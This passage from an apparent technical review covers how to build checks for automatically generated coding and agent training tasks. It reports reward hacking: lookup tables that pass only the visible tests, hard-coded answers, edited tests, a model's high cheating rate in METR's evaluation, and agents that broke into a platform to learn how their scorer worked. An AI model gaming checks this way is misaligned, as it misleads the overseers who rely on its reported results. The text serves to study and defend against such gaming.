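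Training strengthened gaming in the other two experiments but not here, possibly because a lookup table works wherever the tests are visible, while a mistake that happens to pass one task is little help on the next. Model size and training length may also matter. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer runs, and Helff and colleagues saw no gap until halfway through theirs.

Even without lasting damage to the solver, the extra 8.37 points raise the measured success rate but don't reflect greater ability, so a curriculum controller could still make the tasks harder too soon.

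### Capable agents and hidden tests

A search for the highest score can favour a trivial solution even when the model's weights don't change. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Absolute Zero*) gave coding agents 30 large jobs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the instructions required.

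One job was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests.

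Such deliberate shortcuts were rare in *SpecBench*. Most gaps between scores on the visible and hidden tests came from incomplete work. In one database task, each type of query worked alone but failed in combination with others, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A low hidden score can therefore show that a system doesn't work without showing that the agent gamed the task.

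How evaluators count gaming can also change their estimate of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

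| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest figure is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several important long tasks. METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An automatic curriculum that counts every pass as a success uses the same rule that produced the highest estimate.

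### Telling gaming from a reasonable reading

METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. Some apparent gaming may therefore be a reasonable response to an unclear task. Suppose the instructions for the sorting task specify ascending order, but one visible test passes only if the list 5, 8 is returned as 8, 5. No correct sort can pass that test. A solver that writes an exception for this list may be gaming the check, or it may be treating the test as an example of what the user wants.

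Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that coding agents were much more likely to hard-code, or write answers to specific tests into the program, when a problem was unclear. They gave three companies' agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems were unclear because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of the clear problems and 44.4% (four of nine) of the unclear ones. The rates were 2.1% and 33.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code, and 0% and 22.2% for Google's Gemini CLI. Nine problems is a small sample, but all three agents hard-coded more often on the unclear problems.

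On some of these problems, hard-coding answers or changing the tests was practically the only way to pass, so doing so doesn't show that the agent tends to cheat. Training would still reinforce the behavior, which could then spread to clear tasks. The cause matters mainly for choosing a fix, since an unclear task needs better wording and a lookup table calls for a stronger check.

One way to tell gaming from misunderstanding is to make the instructions clearer and run the task again. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests so that they contradicted the written task, and an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of short programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions but 1% when told to stop and report faulty tests. The loosest instructions told models to pass all the tests, so a high pass rate under them is weak evidence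 of gaming. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the problems under the strictest instructions, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

Letting the solver flag a task for a person and stop can reduce how often it passes contradictory tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested this on such tasks from real software projects. GPT-5 passed 54% of them even with strict instructions, but only 9% when it could flag them. The option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some passing solutions changed how the program compared results with the expected values, which no sensible reading of the tasks would call for.

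A third approach is to try the solution on new inputs. If the sorting task did not specify a direction, a function that sorted in descending order would fail the tests, but it would still apply one rule to every list, which a lookup table does not do. Someone has to look at what the function does to tell the two apart, because a hidden test shows only a pass or a fail. In Gabor and colleagues' results on the clear problems, six Claude Code solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two were legitimate attempts, three used rough rules that worked only in some cases, and one was gaming.

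Reading the code helps, and a language model can do some of the reading. When Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, it raised one false alarm and had no known misses on the clear problems, although people had not reviewed every solution it accepted. It disagreed with the human reviewers on four of the nine unclear problems, and the researchers thought either judgment was reasonable in most of those cases.

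## Writing a check the solver cannot see

Reading solutions for signs of gaming takes time, and a training run can produce millions of attempts. A better check reduces this work by making most trivial solutions fail. Its designer has to decide how to keep the solver from accessing it and where to get the right answer.

### Repairing the sorting task

The weak check on the sorting task ran three lists that the solver could read. A stronger check waits until the solver has submitted its function, then draws ten new lists at random and runs the function on a machine the solver cannot reach. It tests two properties of each result:

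- Each number is at least as large as the one before it.
- The result contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Only the correctly sorted list has both properties, so the check needs no stored answers. The lookup table now fails because the lists are new. A function that returns its input unchanged fails the first property unless all ten lists are already in order. A function that returns an empty list fails the second. Editing the visible test file has no effect because the check doesn't use it.

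A trivial solution can still pass by calling the language's built-in sort, which the task forbids. It returns correctly sorted lists, so no test of the output can detect the violation. The designer also has to disable the built-in sort or inspect the submitted code.

### When more tests don't help

Suppose each list has five numbers drawn from 0 to 9, and the solver submits a function that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers. About 30% of such lists contain no repeats, so the function passes each list with probability 0.3. The draws are independent, which makes the probability of passing all ten

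0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

or about one in 170,000.

Now suppose the generator writes the check and draws the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so the same faulty function passes all ten lists 99.99% of the time. Testing 90 more lists from the same range would hardly change that. If the generator makes a choice like this in one task out of 20, the average chance of a false pass is about 5%, more than 8,000 times the first figure.

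The danger is greatest when the generator and the solver overlook repeated numbers for the same reason. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found, using five models, that models carry mistakes from code into tests. They collected faulty programs the models had written and had the models write tests for them. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone, in a fresh session, caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

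Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when it saw the code and then questioned its own tests. Tests based only on the description were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour but still caught more faults, which suggests that the other tests more often expected the wrong result.

Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose difficult ones. They excluded any program that failed more than half of the existing tests and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task.

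Using a different model to write the tests may help. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found less similarity among test cases than among solutions, although test cases from the same model still resembled each other. But different models can also miss the same faults. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), model-written tests miss faults in human-written code much more often than faults in model-written code.

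Separate models also remove a conflict of interest. A single model that writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code while testing it, can write trivial tests and collect the solver's reward for passing them. Hiding the code prevents this, but the tests then stay generic and miss faults specific to the program. *Code-A1* (2026) therefore trains two models with opposing rewards and lets the test writer see the code. It reports better results than self-play with a single model. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing faulty code makes tests worse, but they only prompted their test writer, whereas *Code-A1* rewards its test writer for exposing faults.

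### Where the right answer comes from

A check is more independent if its right answers come from something other than the generator's opinion. The table compares six possibilities.

| Basis of the check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the task's own program | Any output that differs from the program's | A program that doesn't match its description | Limits tasks to those that a program defines |
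| Held-out tests | Answers stored for the visible tests | Wrong expected results and cases that no test covers | Needs extra tests, ideally of a different kind |
| General properties of a right answer | Any result that breaks a listed property, on any number of new inputs | Wrong results that have all the listed properties | Someone must find a sufficient set of properties |
| Code that worked before a bug | Failures in behaviour that the project's tests cover | Behaviour that the tests don't cover | Needs a working project with good tests |
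| A document withheld from the solver | Answers that differ from the one drawn from the document | Misreadings by the generator, errors in the document and lucky guesses | Needs a large and reliable collection of documents |
| A second model as judge | Shortcuts that are recognisable in the solution | Mistakes that the judge shares or overlooks | An extra model call for each attempt |

Running a program is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the task is about what that program does. In *Absolute Zero*'s deduction puzzles, the solver has to predict what a given program returns, so Python's output is correct by definition. But in the second-largest-number task, running the generator's faulty worked solution would reproduce the mistake.

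Checking general properties of an answer works best when a correct answer is easier to recognise than to find. If the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, a check can confirm that the answer is in the list and that exactly one distinct value is larger. Many tasks have no such complete test. If the task is to find the shortest delivery route, a program can easily confirm that a route visits every address, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as solving the task.

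Held-out tests work less well if they come from the same pool as the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three Claude Code solutions used rough rules that don't work in general but passed both sets, because the original tests covered the possible inputs poorly and a random split gives both sets the same gaps. *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, partly avoids this problem by using hidden tests that combine features.

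Legitimate solutions can also fail hidden tests, though in *EvilGenie* those that passed all the visible tests never failed more than one hidden test. Distinguishing honest mistakes from cheating matters more for measuring how often a model cheats than for assigning rewards, since an incorrect program should fail either way.

A model acting as a judge can catch shortcuts that pass all the tests. Gabor and colleagues compared seven models in this role. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases of gaming or rough rules. There were only 12 such cases, too few to rank the better judges. The agents were also not trained against these judges. A solver rewarded for satisfying a judge may learn to write solutions that look legitimate, so the judge's error rate could rise during training. To reduce the cost, Gabor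 and colleagues suggest running held-out tests first and sending fewer solutions to the judge.

### Self-play SWE-RL: starting from code that works

A working software project can supply the right behaviour before the generator writes a task. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses real projects this way, with one model of 32 billion weights both creating and repairing bugs. The model is given the project's code and the software needed to run it, but has to work out how to run the tests.

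As the generator, the model must hand over five files:

- a script that runs the chosen tests
- a list of the test files that the system will restore before scoring
- a parser, which is a small program that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test
- a patch, or file of code changes, that introduces the bug
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests to hide the bug

In a project with a sorting function, for example, the generator could break the handling of repeated numbers and delete the test that covers them. The system then runs seven consistency tests on the package.

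| Consistency test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| All listed test files exist in the original project, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch changes | Invented test files, or weakened tests that the system would not restore |
| The parser reliably gives a result for each test | Test output that the system can't interpret |
| Enough tests pass on the original code | A broken script or too few working tests |
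| The bug patch changes a minimum number of code files | Bugs with too small a scope |
| Enough tests that passed on the original code fail after the bug patch | Code changes that break little or nothing |
| Some of those failing tests pass after the weakening patch | A weakening patch that doesn't hide any of the bug |
| For each file in the bug patch, restoring only that file makes at least one failing test pass | Changes that have nothing to do with the bug |

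The last test can also reject a valid task. If two files each contain a fault that breaks the same tests, restoring either file alone leaves all of those tests failing.

The solver receives the buggy project with its weakened tests. It also receives the weakening patch in reverse, which shows the tests before the generator changed them. A standard message describes the reversed patch as an improvement to the test suite and asks the solver to fix the code. In the sorting example, the solver would see the broken function and the deleted test for repeated numbers.

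The system withholds the original code, the patch that introduced the bug and the project's version history so that the solver cannot look up the working code. To score a repair, the system applies it to the buggy project, restores the original test files and runs the generator's script and parser. The solver's reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The system reuses some failed repairs as new starting points, so the solver also practises fixing its own mistakes.

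Restoring the test files undoes any edits the solver makes to them, but the solver can still read the tests and could submit a lookup table of the expected outputs. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they list it as a limitation and suggest keeping some tests private.

The check is largely independent of the generator because the expected behaviour comes from the existing project and its tests. The generator still chooses which tests count and writes the script and parser, so mistakes in those steps can affect the result.

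Wei and colleagues also explain why a generator with too much control over the tests could stop the solver from learning. The generator's reward is −1 for an inconsistent package, −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the measured success rate. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest at a true success rate of about 0.2. A generator free to write its own tests could write one that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does.

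Running the test twice would catch simple randomness, but not a test that calculates its result from the text of the submitted code. Each repair would get the same result every time, but that result would be unrelated to the repair's quality. Restoring the project's own test files blocks this, but the generator could still plant random failures in the code and make the code too obscure to repair. Wei and colleagues don't report seeing these theoretical strategies in training.

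Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of paired comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10.4-point gain. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the training tasks never did. The model also kept scoring higher than a version trained in the same environments with human-written or human-curated bug descriptions and tests. The standard training run used 512 H100 processors.

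The solver's improvement also depended on the kind of bugs it trained on. It improved least when the generator was simply told to introduce bugs, which tended to produce trivial one-line changes. It improved most when the generator either removed substantial pieces of code or reversed past changes to the project. Rewarding the generator for difficulty gave almost no advantage over rewarding it only for passing the consistency tests. No reported comparison removes the consistency tests or hides some of the tests from the solver, so the gains don't show how much either measure contributes.

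### SPICE: withholding the document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the document-based system that Fan and colleagues compared with *DARC*, and it comes from a different group than *Explorer-Zero*. It hides the source of the answer from the solver instead of hiding a set of tests. One model plays both roles. As the generator, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, then writes a question and a reference answer based on it. As the solver, it sees only the question, and a program compares its answer with the reference.

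One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the generator produced a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states directly. A later question involved a planet whose moon and star are the same sizes as ours and whose moon, 374,000 km away, exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The solver had to find the star's distance from the planet. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The reference answer was the passage's figure of 149.6 million km.

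The generator can read the document while the solver cannot, so the generator's answer is more likely to be right than one written from memory. But the generator still has to read the document correctly, and *SPICE* does not separately confirm that the answer follows from it. A question counts as valid if it has the right format and can be parsed. If the generator misreads the passage, the solver loses reward for a correct answer. Self-play SWE-RL has nearly the opposite strength and weakness, since its solver can see the tests but the right behaviour comes from working code.

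Hiding the answer also doesn't prevent guessing. Some *SPICE* questions have four options, so a solver that knows nothing passes a quarter of the time. The generator's reward is

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where s is again the measured success rate. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when half the attempts pass. If two of eight random guesses are correct, it is still 0.82, even though the result says nothing about the solver's ability.

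Training with *SPICE* raised the average score over eleven benchmarks by 5.7 to 11.9 points on four models. Liu and colleagues also reran *Absolute Zero* on the same models, and *SPICE* scored 2.2 to 4.2 points higher. The two methods differ in their tasks and rewards as well as in the check. In a more direct test on the 4-billion-weight model, *SPICE* scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them.

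That test suggests that documents help, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from more reliable answers. Documents also supply new subjects and facts, which could make the questions more useful even if the answers were no more accurate.

### How a hidden check becomes known

A solver can learn about hidden tests from its rewards, even if it never opens the test files, because each reward depends on those tests. Suppose a task asks for 20 true-or-false answers and the key never changes. If the reward is the number of correct answers, the solver could start with any guess, change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. It would know the whole key after at most 21 attempts. If the reward only shows whether all 20 answers are correct, the solver would need about 524,000 attempts on average to find the key by trying combinations one by one.

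In training, this doesn't require a deliberate search, because the solver's weights gradually adapt to whatever the check rewards. If the hidden lists in a sorting task never contain negative numbers, a function that mishandles negative numbers gets the full reward every time. The solver can learn to make the same mistake across many tasks if their checks share that gap.

A pass-or-fail reward reveals less about the tests than a reward based on the share of tests passed, but it also gives the solver less guidance when it is close to a correct answer. Fresh test cases can limit leakage without reducing that guidance. The check can draw new lists for each group of eight attempts, use the same lists for all eight so that the comparison is fair, and then discard them. The solver can still learn what kind of lists to expect, so the lists need to vary widely.

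Tests also stop being independent evidence of success once a designer uses them to choose between versions of a model, because the chosen version may have done well on them partly by luck. The final measurement therefore needs separate tests that were not used for training or selection.

An agent with tools can look for the check in the project's history, the files left by earlier runs or any network service it can reach. Keeping the tests outside the solver's folder is not enough if the agent can reach them another way, so the scoring program should run in a separate environment with its own access controls. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys.

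The safest checks therefore keep working even when the solver knows their design. A solver could read the sorting check's code and still gain little, because the check generates its lists only after the solver submits its function. But a solver that learns the one reference answer to a *SPICE* question can pass without reasoning.

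## Testing a task before it is accepted into training

Even when the solver can't access a task's check, the check may reject correct work or pass an agent that did nothing. An admission gate runs a series of tests for such faults on each generated task, and only tasks that pass every test enter training.

### Eight tests, with difficulty last

Suppose the generator has written a task for a customer-service agent at an online shop. A customer wants to return the lamp in order 17 and get the refund on a gift card. The check looks up the order in the shop's database, and the reference solution is a single call to the shop's return tool. Of the three failure cases, one returns a different item, one refunds a credit card, and one exchanges the lamp instead of returning it. A gate could test this task in the following order.

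| Step | Test | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database, the tools and the check all run | Tasks with broken code or missing records |
| 2 | The check gives the same verdict twice on the same final state | Checks that depend on chance or on the machine |
| 3 | The reference solution passes, starting from a fresh copy of the database | Impossible tasks and checks that reject the intended solution |
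| 4 | Every failure case fails | Checks that accept near misses |
| 5 | An agent that does nothing fails | Tasks that are complete before they start |
| 6 | The instruction contains everything the solver needs | Tasks in which only the generator knows what it meant |
| 7 | An agent told to cheat can't pass | Checks that the solver could read, edit or trick |
| 8 | The current solver passes some attempts but not all | Tasks that are too easy or too hard |

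This order saves computing time. The first five steps only require running code, while steps 6 and 7 need a careful reader or an agent, and step 8 needs several full attempts by the solver. Measuring difficulty earlier would also be unreliable, because the success rate is only meaningful if the check works.

*FACET* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, states part of this gate as a formula. It accepts a task if

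B ∧ ¬ν(e₀) ∧ (e_T ≠ ⊥) ∧ ν(e_T)

B means that the environment builds, and ν(e) means that the check passes in state e. The state before any work is e₀, the state after the reference solution runs is e_T, and ⊥ stands for a solution that crashes. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The formula covers steps 1, 3 and 5, but not the failure cases. If the check for the lamp task only tested whether order 17 had changed, the task would still satisfy the formula, because the check would fail on the untouched order and pass after the lamp was returned. The check would also pass if an agent exchanged the lamp instead of returning it.

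Step 2 is needed because some checks are unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail for no good reason, depending on the operating system or Python version. Two runs detect only the worst cases. If a check gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, two runs disagree in 18% of cases, and ten runs include at least one disagreement in 65%. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several environments, resets everything and replays the whole reference solution, so it also detects an environment that behaves differently the second time.

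A test with an idle agent can catch tasks that count doing nothing as success. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of the airline tasks in TauBench, an existing customer-service benchmark, counted as successes when the agent took no action. They removed those tasks from their experiments. The share is likely high in part because airline agents often have to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. Refusing is a skill worth practising, so a designer may prefer to repair such a task by also checking what the agent told the customer.

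For step 7, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes building an agent that tried to get the full reward with an incomplete or incorrect solution, and discarding every task on which it succeeded. The report also describes generated tasks that asked the solver to treat a program as a "black box", although the solver could open the program and reverse-engineer it. But an attacking agent finds only the tricks it tries, and the solver may discover others during training.

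### XLand's random control player

Comparing an agent with a control that has no skill is older than language-model agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program generated games such as putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. For each proposed game, the system ran ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a control that chose its actions at random. It accepted the game for training only if three conditions held:

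- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent very likely beat the control by a set margin.
- The control's average score was low.

The first condition removes games that are too easy, the second removes games in which the agent's choices don't yet make a difference, and the third removes games that reward almost any activity. Rewards ranged from 0 to 900, and the paper gives example thresholds. One rejects a game if the control's average reward is at least 5. Another requires the agent to beat the control by more than 2 in all ten episodes.

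The thresholds also changed during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a better one, slightly altering the copy's settings.

Removing this selection of games, while keeping the rest of the method, lowered the agent's score at the 10th percentile of the test games by about 65%. This score mainly reflects the games on which the agent did badly. The experiment removed all three conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much the random control contributed.

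Testing a task with an agent that acts at random exposes more faulty tasks than testing it with an agent that does nothing, because it also reveals tasks that any activity would complete. But if the agent calls software tools, most random calls would only produce errors. Failure cases are a better test there, since each one is a plausible attempt that contains a mistake.

### Self-Challenging Agents and the Code-as-Task format

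Zhou and colleagues designed their acceptance check around failure cases. Both roles start from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Before writing a task, the generator uses the environment's tools to look up real records, such as a customer's orders. It then writes the task in a format called Code-as-Task, a four-part package like the one for the second-largest-number task.

The generator's prompt includes an example in which a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, pay with a particular card and cancel a second order. The check looks up both orders and confirms the item, the replacement, the card and the cancellation. One failure case has the wrong replacement, and another has both the wrong replacement and the wrong card. A check that ignored the card would still reject both, so neither case tests whether the check verifies the card. Failure cases would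 be more informative if each changed only one detail.

Each task then goes through an automatic checker. If the task fails, the generator receives the error message and can revise it.

The researchers measured how many candidates survived as they added requirements.

| Parts of the task | Requirement | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and check | The check is runnable code | 47.7% |
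| Instruction, check and solution | The solution also passes | 9.5% |
| All four parts | The failure cases also fail | 5.2% |

The generator has to write more candidates when a smaller share of them pass the check. In a hypothetical example, a designer wants 800 tasks and 5.2% of candidates pass, so the generator has to write about 15,400 (800 ÷ 0.052). If 47.7% passed, it would need to write fewer than 1,700.

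Generating the tasks also took a lot of computing time in the real experiment. For each of the two customer-service environments, it took 32 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 24 hours for the solver's attempts. Using fewer tasks would have hurt the results. In an environment for calculation problems, collecting more attempts on 200 tasks slightly lowered scores on the existing tests. With 400 tasks, more attempts brought only marginal gains, and with 800, scores improved steadily.

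In the main experiment, the solver made 12,000 attempts at 800 tasks and learned to imitate the attempts that passed. The table compares this approach with PAE, an earlier method in which the model writes only instructions and then judges its own attempts. The figures are success rates on existing tests, averaged over four trials.

| Environment | Before training (%) | PAE (%) | Code-as-Task (%) |
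|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Retail service | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline service | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the gain, and the trained model still failed almost every airline task. PAE also doesn't have the generator explore the environment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. On calculation problems, online reinforcement learning, in which the solver keeps making new attempts as it improves, raised the success rate further, from 31.8% to 43.2%. A set of 800 tasks that the researchers helped write and inspect gave better results than the generated tasks.

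### Why a passing solution is not enough

To find out which faults got through, one of the researchers inspected 50 attempts at retail tasks for each version of the format. A false pass was an attempt that got the reward without doing what the instruction asked, such as returning an order instead of exchanging it. A false rejection was an attempt that failed even though the solver made no mistake, often because the task was impossible.

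Requiring each task to have a reference solution that passes its check greatly reduced false rejections, because it removed many impossible tasks. But false passes became more common, and some checks were so lenient that an agent could pass without taking any action.

Checks that accept every solution were rare among the original candidates, but they became more common among accepted tasks once the generator's own solution had to pass the check. A weak generator often gets its solution wrong. A strict check then rejects the solution and the gate discards the task, while a task whose check accepts everything gets through even with a wrong solution.

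Suppose 5 out of 100 candidate tasks have a check that accepts everything, and the generator writes a correct solution for 10% of the other 95. Without failure cases, all five lenient tasks pass the gate along with nine or ten strict ones, so the share of lenient tasks rises from 5% to about a third. With failure cases, the gate rejects all five, because a check that accepts everything also accepts the failure cases.

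With failure cases in place, the researcher found no false passes among the 50 attempts, but this sample is too small to rule out a low false-pass rate. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of finding none would be about 4.5% (0.94^50), so the result only makes rates much above 6% unlikely. The paper's appendix lists 200 labelled attempts per version, but that is probably the total for the four versions, including PAE.

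The labelled attempts also came from a model that had not yet trained on these tasks. A solver rewarded during training for passing the checks might find gaps in them that an untrained one misses. The generator also writes the failure cases, so they cover only the mistakes it predicted.

### Instructions that leave something out

False rejections remained common even with all four parts, mainly because of incomplete instructions. For example, an instruction might ask the solver to return "one of my latest orders" when the task accepts only the order returned by the generator's reference solution. Running that solution doesn't reveal the problem, but a solver that returns a different recent order fails.

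In the retail environment, Zhou and colleagues also deleted order numbers from finished instructions so that the agent would have to identify the customer first. This could have made some instructions ambiguous, though they don't make that connection.

Step 6 therefore requires someone to compare the instruction with the check. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) requires this comparison before accepting a task, along with a reference solution that passes. The private tests may not contain requirements that the agent cannot know.

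In *T1* (2026), a language model reviewed 15,000 generated tasks whose reference solutions had already passed hidden checks. It looked for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts and weak checks. It accepted 5,902 tasks (39%), rated 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847 (39%). The system then tried to repair 6,875 tasks by changing only their instructions. The ratings are a model's judgments, not confirmed defects, but they suggest that many tasks with a working solution still have serious problems.

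*CLI-Universe* (2026) compares a solver's attempts at a task with and without a private hint from the task's plan. If the solver succeeds only with the hint, the instruction may lack something essential. The task could also just be hard, so a reviewer still has to check what information the hint adds.

### Human-built tests that reject correct work

Tasks built from human work have the same problem. SWE-bench uses the tests that developers wrote for their fixes. Some of those tests fail on the original code, and all of them should pass once the fix is in place. Every task should therefore pass steps 3 and 5 of the gate. The solver sees neither the tests nor the fix.

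SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks chosen after a human screening, was supposed to be free of such defects. OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the code that a correct solution didn't need.
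- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One task is to add information about data types to the diagrams that a program draws of code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the developers had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

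OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could have missed defects in the other 445.

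*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure differs partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents for 4.1%.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so a pass doesn't show that a task is sound. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memorization may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it already knew the parameter from a later version of the software.

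A gate could test for overly strict checks by running each one on a second correct solution that someone else wrote from the instruction alone. *CLI-Universe* describes a similar test, which used its test generator on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, an existing benchmark. The benchmark's official solutions passed the generated tests for 91% of the tasks sampled, and for the other 9%, the tests rejected a solution that the benchmark accepts.

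### How the target band collects broken tasks

Even if the gate admits very few broken tasks, they can make up a much larger share of the training set, because the difficulty filter that follows can keep a higher proportion of broken tasks than of sound ones. In another invented example, a gate admits 900 sound tasks and 10 broken ones, so about 1% of the admitted tasks are broken. The solver has already mastered most of the sound tasks, so the target band keeps only 5% of them, or 45. The broken tasks have ambiguous instructions or unreliable checks that pass about half of all attempts, so the band keeps 50% of them, or 5. The solver then trains on 50 tasks, 10% of which are broken.

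The share of broken tasks left after filtering depends on how much more often the difficulty band keeps broken tasks than sound ones. If it kept half of each, the broken share would stay at about 1%. That share can therefore grow as the solver improves, even if the gate works as well as before, because fewer sound tasks remain at the right level.

It also means that a manual audit should sample the tasks the solver will train on. A random sample of 50 from the 910 admitted tasks would contain 0.5 broken ones on average, so it could easily contain none and make the gate look perfect. The 50 tasks that the band keeps contain five broken ones.

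OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how selecting tasks by difficulty can raise the share of flawed ones. The audit covered 138 tasks that a capable model often failed, and 82 of them (59.4%) were flawed. Tests that reject correct solutions make such failures more likely. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, and the share for the whole set would be higher if the 362 unaudited tasks also include flawed ones.

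### Repairing hard tasks instead of discarding them

A strict gate can also remove the tasks that the solver needs most. The more steps a task has, the more chances the generator has to make a mistake in the solution or the check, so hard tasks fail the gate more often. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they used the length of the reference solution as a measure of difficulty. Filtering narrowed the range of solution lengths for tasks from the 8-billion-weight generator but hardly changed it for a 70-billion-weight generator.

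Requiring an agent to succeed at a task before admitting it has a similar effect. *CrossEnv* keeps a task only if at least two of five attempts pass. A sound task with a true success rate of 0.5 meets this requirement 81% of the time, but the chance falls to 26% at a rate of 0.2 and 8% at a rate of 0.1.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such gates shape the curriculum without anyone intending it. Their system, GRADUS, tries to repair rejected tasks while keeping the skills they should teach. It works in environments with fixed rules, such as an airline's booking system. GRADUS first plans the decisions a task should involve, then a language model turns the plan into a specific request with a reference solution.

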